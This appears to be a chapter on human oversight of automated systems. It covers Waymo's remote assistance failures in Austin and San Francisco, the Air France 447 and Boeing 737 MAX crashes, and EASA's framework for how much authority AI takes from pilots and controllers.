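The NTSB investigated four Tesla crashes from 2016 to 2019 and found in each that over-reliance on Autopilot had contributed to the driver's inattention. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention by measuring the force on the steering wheel. During the trip that ended in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, it was active for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. Ford's camera was an improvement on this method, but the San Antonio driver still looked away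 for most of the final seconds before the crash.

NHTSA has since opened two investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The first, in October 2024, followed crashes in poor visibility. The second, in October 2025, followed reports of cars running red lights and driving in the wrong direction.

A different kind of failure occurred in Texas in 2026, when a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the driving system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

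The Ford drivers failed to step in when they should have, while the Tesla driver's intervention overrode the automation. Car makers generally give the driver's pedals and steering priority, which lets a driver correct the system's mistakes but leaves little protection when the driver makes one, such as pressing the wrong pedal. The ground-collision system in US fighter jets overrides the pilot, but only when a crash is imminent. A car would need to detect an imminent crash just as reliably before its maker could safely let it overrule the driver, and the Ford in Philadelphia did not detect the Elantra until 0.4 seconds before impact.

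## Waymo's remote staff who answer questions from driverless cars

The drivers in the Ford crashes had to notice for themselves when the car needed help. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. When the software is unsure about something on the road, the car sends a question to a person in a distant office, who answers but does not steer. This is called remote assistance, and it failed in two ways in the winter of 2025–26. During a power cut in San Francisco, cars sent more questions than the staff could answer in time. In Austin, a staff member gave a car the wrong answer.

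### What the remote agent sees and does

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the video to see what just happened. In most exchanges, the car asks a question and the agent answers it. At roadworks with an unusual row of cones, for example, the car may ask which lane the cones are meant to close. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it. The software keeps processing sensor data while it waits, and it can reject the advice.

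The car doesn't need the remote agent's approval to drive on, and nobody watches it between questions, so the agent is usually neither in the loop nor on the loop. The car resembles the robot in Fong's thesis that sent its operator questions about rocks.

In early 2026, Waymo and six other companies, including Aurora (2026), answered US senator Edward Markey's questions about remote assistance. Waymo wrote that its staff answer a request in "a matter of seconds" on average. The signal typically takes 0.15 seconds one way to offices in the United States and 0.25 seconds to those abroad, so staff spend most of the response time looking at the scene and responding. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves its question before an answer arrives. After each request, the staff member returns to a pool and takes the next one, usually from a different car.

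Short exchanges let a small staff serve many cars, but they leave an agent little time to build situation awareness. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to do this, whereas a remote agent joins a street scene partway through and has seconds to understand it.

### Who answers the questions

According to Waymo's letter, about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Only staff in the United States deal with collisions, police and towing.

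Agents must pass a test for each type of request before handling it live. They practise on recordings of real events and recertify every six months, and an agent who makes a mistake has to retrain before returning to work. Waymo judges them on correctness and handling time, which can conflict when a scene is hard to interpret. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice. The audit is evidence of sound procedures, but it doesn't show how often agents give wrong answers.

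*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, is much more critical. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help, and no federal standards govern the work. Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad, and its agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence, not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive.

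The senator's report also warns about transmission delays, citing research in which a delay of 0.3 seconds could make remote driving dangerous. This matters for companies whose staff can drive the car remotely, such as Tesla, which allows it at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training. When a question takes seconds to answer, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than whether the agent understands the scene.

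### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of the bus. Drivers in both directions had to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

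1. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same.

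Six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary findings don't include why the agent answered "No" or what was on the agent's screen.

The car's sensors had followed the bus as it approached, and the car had correctly stopped on its own before it asked its question. The agent began viewing the scene only when the question arrived and, with Waymo's usual tools, would have had to rewind the video to see what had happened earlier. Passing traffic may have blocked the view or made the bus look as if it wasn't loading.

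The question was also poorly designed for a quick reply because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A wrong "No" could have led to a child's death, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty taxi waiting a little longer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that sends a car past a possible school bus.

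All seven companies told the Senate that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and the doubt is justified for questions about a bus's signals. If an agent proposes a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But a car sends a question about a bus's signals because its software can't interpret them confidently, so it has much less information to check the answer against.

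The agent was in Michigan, so staffing abroad cannot explain the mistake. In Austin, the car dropped a correct response because a person gave it wrong advice, which is roughly the reverse of the hospital experiments, where doctors gave up correct judgements because of wrong advice from a machine.

### Software errors at other school buses

Most of what is publicly known about Waymo's earlier school bus violations suggests that the software caused them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, describes an error introduced in August 2025 by a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus, but then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The software already had a rule against obstructing buses, but the rule had not previously caused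 this behaviour.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the error in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the error but no collisions. The recall report does not mention remote staff in any of these cases.

The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district had counted 23 by late January, Education Week (2026) reports. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars away from schools when pupils arrive and leave, according to Shepardson (2026) in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

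On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The investigation covers 2,895 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished the recall update. The agency will also examine what caused these later incidents.

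The query does not establish that the software fix failed. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Some of the later incidents may also have a cause that the fix did not address. The Austin incident of 12 January happened after the update, but the update was meant to stop cars from driving on just to get out of a bus's way and could not correct a remote agent's wrong answer.

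Distinguishing software errors from human errors helps in choosing a remedy, but it does not determine who is responsible. In Austin, the agent gave the wrong answer, but Waymo had decided how to phrase the question and that one person's "No" was enough.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo's record at school buses may be about ten times worse than that of human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The estimate is hard to check without knowing how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped bus. Human drivers also often break the law on stopping for school buses, as five of the six vehicles did in Austin.

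### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's customers, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but in some cases a car first sent a request for an agent to confirm what it should do. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

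The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. The figure may count some cars more than once, since Fortune reported at the time that Waymo operated "hundreds" in the city. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

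Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's explanation supports his view of the software. Each request was a reasonable precaution, but the company had not limited how many cars could depend on the same staff at once.

Waymo told the Senate in a letter that it plans staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. This works when cars run into difficulties independently, because most of them don't need help at any given moment. But a blackout gives many cars the same difficulty at once. With 70 agents for 3,000 cars, some cars would have to wait if more than about 2% of the fleet requested help at once.

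### How a backlog grows

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly waiting times can rise. Suppose 50 agents take 30 seconds per question, so together they can answer 100 a minute. On an ordinary day, 60 questions arrive each minute and the agents keep up. During a blackout, 140 arrive each minute for half an hour, and then the rate returns to 60.

| Minutes since the blackout began | Questions waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
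|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 400 | 4 minutes |
| 30 | 1,200 | 12 minutes |
| 45 | 600 | 6 minutes |
| 60 | 0 | None |

During the blackout, 140 questions arrive each minute and agents answer 100, so the backlog grows by 40 a minute. A question's wait in minutes is the number of questions ahead of it divided by 100. Afterwards, 60 questions arrive each minute, so agents can reduce the backlog by 40 a minute. Half an hour of excess demand therefore takes another half hour to clear, causing an hour of delays in total.

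The example assumes that agents answer questions in order and that no car withdraws one. In reality, many cars solve the problem themselves, which shortens the queue. But if a confusing scene raised the time per question from 30 to 45 seconds, the agents could answer only 67 a minute, and the backlog would grow by 73 a minute instead of 40. Stalled cars also block other cars, which may then need help.

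The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking each other, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first instead of answering requests in order of arrival.

Smith also questions whether a car should be allowed to wait in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Waymo classifies its cars as SAE Level 4, meaning that within a restricted area the system does all the driving and can reach a safe stop by itself. Smith argues that a car that pauses in the lane instead may belong in Level 3. Stopping keeps the car from driving into something its system can't interpret, but it can endanger people who need the road.

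### The burden on police and firefighters

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services during the blackout. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. Emergency crews had to move at least two of the cars. The surge in requests also slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach Waymo, and in one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

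Much shorter delays can matter too. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to move a Waymo. The officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving with Waymo's help and drive it into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* counts at least six similar cases in which emergency workers had to step in.

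Waymo has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. Training helps them move a taxi faster, but they still have to leave other work to do it. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed with San Francisco officials that emergency crews should not have to move its cars so often.

### Waymo's remedies

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic signals with fewer requests for confirmation. In the invented example, cutting questions by 30%, from 140 to 98 a minute, would prevent a backlog. Twenty more agents would also prevent one but would have little to do on ordinary days. However, asking fewer questions means that cars lose a check at intersections where it might have been useful.

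Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it has for each car or when it would increase capacity. Without this information, the city cannot judge whether these changes would be enough for another blackout.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told the Senate that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when they are overloaded. This limits future demand on staff but does not help cars already stuck in traffic. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut the mobile connection, so no agent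 could answer. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over, but finding one may be difficult on a damaged or crowded street.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports in its letter that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This result is for cars operating with remote staff available. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the safety of the cars and remote staff together is what matters.

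Crash rates, however, do not count some harms, such as a taxi illegally passing a school bus without a collision or a stalled taxi blocking an ambulance. A good safety record also applies only to the software that produced it, and the August 2025 release introduced a new error into a fleet that had already driven millions of miles.

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) is investigating and lists the injuries as minor. Waymo says the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The company also issued recalls in 2026 because its software could drive cars into standing water (NHTSA, 2026) and into closed construction zones on freeways (separate NHTSA notice). Remote assistance can prevent such software errors only if the car detects that it needs help.

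The public record also cannot show whether remote staff prevent more errors than they cause. A wrong answer is investigated if it leads to a traffic violation, but no one notices when a correct answer prevents a violation. To find out, researchers would need to know how many questions the cars send, how often staff answer wrongly and what the cars would have done without an answer.

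## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner in flight cannot stop and request guidance, as a Waymo car often can, so its pilots have to take over at once when the automation fails. In 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 lost control of their aircraft within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to keep it up. All three aircraft crashed, killing a total of 574 people.

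The automation on these aircraft followed fixed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning. The accidents still influence thinking about AI, including European rules for AI that works with pilots and air traffic controllers, because crews would face much the same difficulties with any kind of software. The crews had to work out what the automation was doing, which warnings to believe and how much of the flying was now up to them.

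### Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds

The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using flight recorders that had lain on the Atlantic seabed for 23 months.

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and in light turbulence. The captain had just left for a rest break. The less experienced of the two copilots was flying, and the other was monitoring.

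Airliners measure their speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes on Air France 447, and the three speed measurements stopped agreeing. The computers rejected them, and the autopilot disconnected. The engines and control surfaces worked normally until the crash.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. |
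| 2:10:10 | A stall warning sounds for about three seconds. |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again. The aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling up. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain comes back. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the warning stops. |
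| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the warning starts again. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. It then loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. It peaked at about 38,000 feet, where it was too slow to keep flying. The angle of attack later exceeded 40 degrees.

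### What the crew saw and heard

The pilots first noticed the autopilot alarm, which signalled that the autopilot had disconnected but not why. The computers had detected the conflicting speeds, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The monitoring pilot read the messages out in no clear order. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. About a minute later, the pilot flying said he had the impression that they "have speed" and cut the thrust to idle.

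The cockpit was also noisy. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning.

The pilot flying may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which would have been a good reason to dismiss the stall warning. In its usual mode, called normal law, an A330 limits the angle of attack so that it cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the computers lost reliable speed readings, they switched to alternate law, which lacks that protection. The monitoring pilot announced the change, but BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have grasped what it implied. This would be mode confusion, in which a person acts as if a system were in one mode when it is in another.

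The flight director, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot where to point the nose, may also have encouraged him to pull up. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then reappeared by themselves in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The recorder did not store the bars' position, so the investigators could only infer whether he followed them.

### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

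The software treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, and without a valid angle it could not give a stall warning. Engineers had chosen this rule to prevent false alarms, since the sensors need enough airflow to work. They had not designed it for an aircraft falling almost flat with its nose up, when the measured speed can drop below 60 knots even in a severe stall.

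The warning therefore did the opposite of what a pilot would expect. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was correct, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. At least twice, he then pulled up and it stopped. The captain, who had missed the beginning, heard the warning come and go and had little chance of working out why.

This perverse feedback made recovery harder, but it didn't cause the stall. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. BEA judges that it was probably too late to regain control by the time the warning began to stop and restart.

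Other crews had doubted stall warnings, as the copilots did. The investigators studied earlier flights on which A330s and similar aircraft lost their speed readings, and almost all the crews that heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. In alternate law, turbulence can set off brief warnings that stop by themselves, which gives pilots a reason to ignore the next one.

### What the sudden handover demanded

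Within seconds, the pilot flying had to manually control an aircraft that responded differently from usual. In alternate law, sideways movements of the stick acted directly on the wings' control surfaces, and he overcorrected as the aircraft rolled from side to side. The margin for error was also small, because at cruising altitude the angle of attack was normally only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggered the stall warning.

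Meanwhile, the crew had to identify the fault and remember that a procedure existed for it. Both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude, in a scenario they knew in advance and without the large number of messages. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

Even in alternate law, the aircraft would have stayed almost level without any forward or backward movement of the stick. The pilots needed only to keep the wings level with gentle corrections and add some thrust. The false speeds lasted 61 seconds at most. But the pilots could have known how little was needed only if they had already understood the fault.

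The pilots also had trouble seeing what each other was doing, so the observability that Johnson and colleagues require of machines was missing between the two people as well. An A330 pilot steers with a small stick at the side of the seat, and the other pilot cannot easily see its movements. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down, but he gave no target angle or altitude and then returned to the messages.

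BEA lists the copilot's "inappropriate control inputs" among the causes of the accident. Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had stayed close to their flight path. Like this crew, they had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. They survived because they did not pull up, so their survival was weak evidence that the procedure worked. Airlines, Airbus and regulators had nonetheless treated the procedure as adequate protection while they replaced the probes.

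### MCAS and its single sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up further when the angle of attack is already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, examines how Boeing assessed the risks. In the original design, MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when one of the two angle-of-attack sensors gave a high enough reading, even if the other disagreed. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the reading was still high five seconds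 after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Two switches between the pilots could stop MCAS completely by cutting off electric power to the stabiliser. Using them was part of an existing procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", one that keeps moving when it shouldn't. But the pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, wrote in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned it.

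### Lion Air: one crew recovers and the next does not

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new one read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the 737's stall warning began to shake the captain's control column just after take-off. Alerts indicated that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were correct, and looked down for a checklist. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat told the captain the aircraft was diving.

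After three automatic movements of the stabiliser, the captain recognised a runaway and used the cut-off switches. He later turned the power back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again and left it off. Even with a third person in the cockpit to help, more than two minutes passed between the captain's urgency call and the final cut-off. The crew flew on to Jakarta with the control column still shaking.

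After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts but left out the shaking column and the cut-off switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight.

That crew took off the following morning and encountered the same fault. The first officer retracted the flaps, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds. KNKT's timeline puts the first opposing trim command 11 seconds after the stabiliser began moving. The pilots then extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes. They could not have known why the trouble had stopped. When the flaps came back up, the voice recorder captured no discussion of it.

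MCAS then activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain repeatedly countered it while the first officer spent more than a minute finding the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it aloud. The checklist addressed a real fault, but not the one forcing the nose down. The crew's trim inputs were too small to offset the last few MCAS movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

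### Ethiopian Airlines: a warning was not enough

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. The directive described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to use the cut-off switches and leave them off.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS acted twice, the pilots discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the stabiliser was still tilted towards nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. With the electric power off, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, which is harder at high speed.

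About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim movements, which suggests that somebody had turned the power back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB (2022) criticized the investigation in its own comments for paying too little attention to human performance. The two positions are compatible, because MCAS created the emergency and a different response might have ended it, as the first Lion Air crew showed. Designers have to consider whether an ordinary crew would respond in time, and two of the three crews that faced this emergency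 did not.

### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement and "take immediate action" to counter it, and would follow the runaway procedure if the movement continued. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

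Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore did not experience the shaking control column or the speed and altitude alerts that a false sensor reading also produces. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

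The procedure also poorly matched what pilots experienced. Boeing expected them to recognise continuous trim movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped whenever they used the trim switches and started again a few seconds later. Like the stall warning on Air France 447, it seemed to respond to the pilot's actions, which made the fault harder to recognise.

### Automation that withdrew and automation that acted unseen

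The table compares the two failures.

| | Air France 447 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| False measurement | Airspeed | Angle of attack |
| Use of sensors | Computers compared three speeds and rejected them | MCAS relied on one of two sensors |
| What the automation did | Disconnected and left the flying to the crew | Kept pushing the nose down against the crew |
| What the pilots had to do | Keep the aircraft steady by hand | Identify the runaway and cut the power |
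| What nobody told them | That the speeds were unreliable | On Lion Air, that MCAS existed |

The Air France crew knew that the autopilot had stopped but not what they now had to do. The Lion Air crews thought they were flying by hand, but software was also moving the tail. More practice at manual flying might have helped the Air France copilots. It would have been less useful to the Lion Air pilots, who could hold the nose up for minutes at a time but did not know what was pushing it down.

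The obvious remedy for MCAS is to compare sensors, but this would not have prevented the Air France crash, because the A330 already compared its sensors. When two sensors disagree, software usually cannot determine which one is right, so the safe choice is to stop using both. The system then shuts off instead of acting on a wrong reading. This works well for MCAS, because pilots can fly a 737 MAX without it, but it is riskier for a system that has been doing most of the flying.

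### What changed

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes how Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation for each high reading and restricted how far it can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots had to complete simulator training before flying the aircraft again.

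The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers who assume that pilots will respond quickly to a failure consider every alert that could accompany it. It also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions. In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to ensure that safety assessments of significant design changes use realistic pilot response times.

Air France replaced the probe model on its A330s and A340s within two weeks of the 2009 crash. It added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed.

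Regulators were slower to improve the information that cockpits give crews. The BEA had recommended studying a dedicated warning for when the computers detect a fault such as conflicting speed readings. The NTSB notes that the European response was rated only "partially adequate" and that the recommendation was closed by early February 2019, about five weeks before the Ethiopian crash. The NTSB then made a similar recommendation, calling for systems that show pilots which action matters most when many alerts appear together.

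### Have pilots lost their manual skills?

The copilots of Air France 447 had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They could not easily have learned it at work either, because much of the world's airspace separates aircraft at cruising altitudes by only 1,000 feet vertically, and KNKT explains that aircraft need an autopilot to fly there. The accident is a standard example of deskilling, but it is closer to Bainbridge's warning that later generations of operators would never acquire manual skills.

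Long-haul pilots get little manual practice at any altitude. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes each time, he had less than three hours of manual flying, under 1% of the total. BEA cited an internal Air France review that found some long-haul and newly trained pilots had poor flying skills.

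Experimental evidence suggests that some flying skills fade more than others. In 2014, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Despite years of automated flying, the pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

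The experiment was small and did not reproduce the shock of a sudden failure at high altitude, so it cannot show that the Air France copilots' hand control was sound. It does suggest that hand-flying practice should include working out what has gone wrong. Simulator sessions can teach this only if the failures come as a surprise, but BEA observed that pilots usually know what to expect in these sessions.

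### The safety record of automated flight

Flying has become much safer as aircraft have become more automated. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted an average of one accident for every 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 and one for every 810,000 in 2020–2024. In 2024, there were seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights, or one in 5.8 million.

Automation does not account for the whole improvement, because engines, weather forecasts, navigation and training improved over the same period. But returning to older cockpits would bring back accidents that automation now prevents. For example, the A330's normal law stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft by pulling too hard.

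However, the overall accident rate is a poor guide to the safety of any single system. Airlines were already very safe when the 737 MAX entered service, but two of the new aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

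## European rules for AI that works with pilots and air traffic controllers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation rules. It is preparing for software that learns its behaviour from data, unlike the software on Air France 447 and the 737 MAX, which followed rules engineers had written. EASA's framework sorts learning-based software by how much authority it takes over from the pilot or controller.

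### From assistance to autonomy

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024, covers assistance and teaming in detail. EASA says there that a person or system has authority if it can make a decision without needing its partner's approval. The table adds Level 0, which EASA lists in a September conference paper (EASA, 2026). Quotation marks show the agency's own wording.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
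|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or a link to decisions | – | Software filters sensor data in the background |
| 1A, augmentation | "Automation support" to gathering or analysing information | Full | Software forecasts how busy a controller's sector will be |
| 1B, assistance | "Automation support to decision-making" | Full | Software suggests a radio frequency, and the pilot accepts or changes it |
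| 2A, cooperation | "Directed decision and automatic action implementation" | Full | Software continues an automatic landing unless the pilot breaks it off |
| 2B, collaboration | "Supervised automatic decision and action implementation" | Partial | A virtual co-pilot shares tasks with a human pilot and discusses changes of plan |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | "Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation" | Limited, after an alert | An operator supervising many drones ends one drone's flight after an alert |
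| 3B, unsupervised automation | "Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation" | None | Drones fly without anyone able to step in |

The examples for Levels 1B to 3A come from EASA, and the others are illustrations.

Only Level 2, which covers cooperation and collaboration, counts as human-AI teaming. In cooperation, the system "works to help the end user accomplish his or her own goal", and designers fix in advance which tasks it does. In collaboration, person and system "work together and jointly to achieve a predefined shared goal". They share situation awareness and can reassign tasks as they go. During a descent, for example, the software could manage speed while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. EASA also says that a task can belong to the person or the system, but not to both at once. The 737 MAX did not meet this principle, since MCAS and the pilots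 moved the same stabiliser in opposite directions.

"Full" authority can be less complete than it sounds. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a control-tower assistant that it places at Level 2A. The assistant proposes the order in which aircraft use a runway and puts the new order into effect if the controller does nothing for a short time. The controller can veto the change, but the software doesn't need approval, so by EASA's definition it has some authority. A busy controller may accept a change without noticing it.

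At Level 2B, the user has only partial authority, but EASA says the user always remains accountable. According to African Pilot (2026), the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA argue that accountability and authority must match. This principle is hard to reconcile with Level 2B unless the pilot can understand and reverse the software's decisions in time.

### What EASA asks of designers

For collaboration, the software needs its own "situation representation", a model of the aircraft, its surroundings and the user's state from which it can predict what comes next. EASA uses the word "representation" because software is not aware of anything. Users should be able to see the parts of this model relevant to their current task and correct the model.

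Another objective is for the software to detect poor decisions in time-critical situations, using signs such as stress in the pilot's voice, and suggest better ones while there is still time. This can conflict with accepting the pilot's corrections, because software that accepts a mistaken correction may no longer recognise the decisions that follow from it as poor. Designers therefore have to keep the software's own evidence available even after a user overrules the software.

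EASA ties explanations to the time available:

- Before an action, the crew should hear about anything that affects the flight. Software that can lower the landing gear should announce it first, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs and a surprise could startle the pilots.
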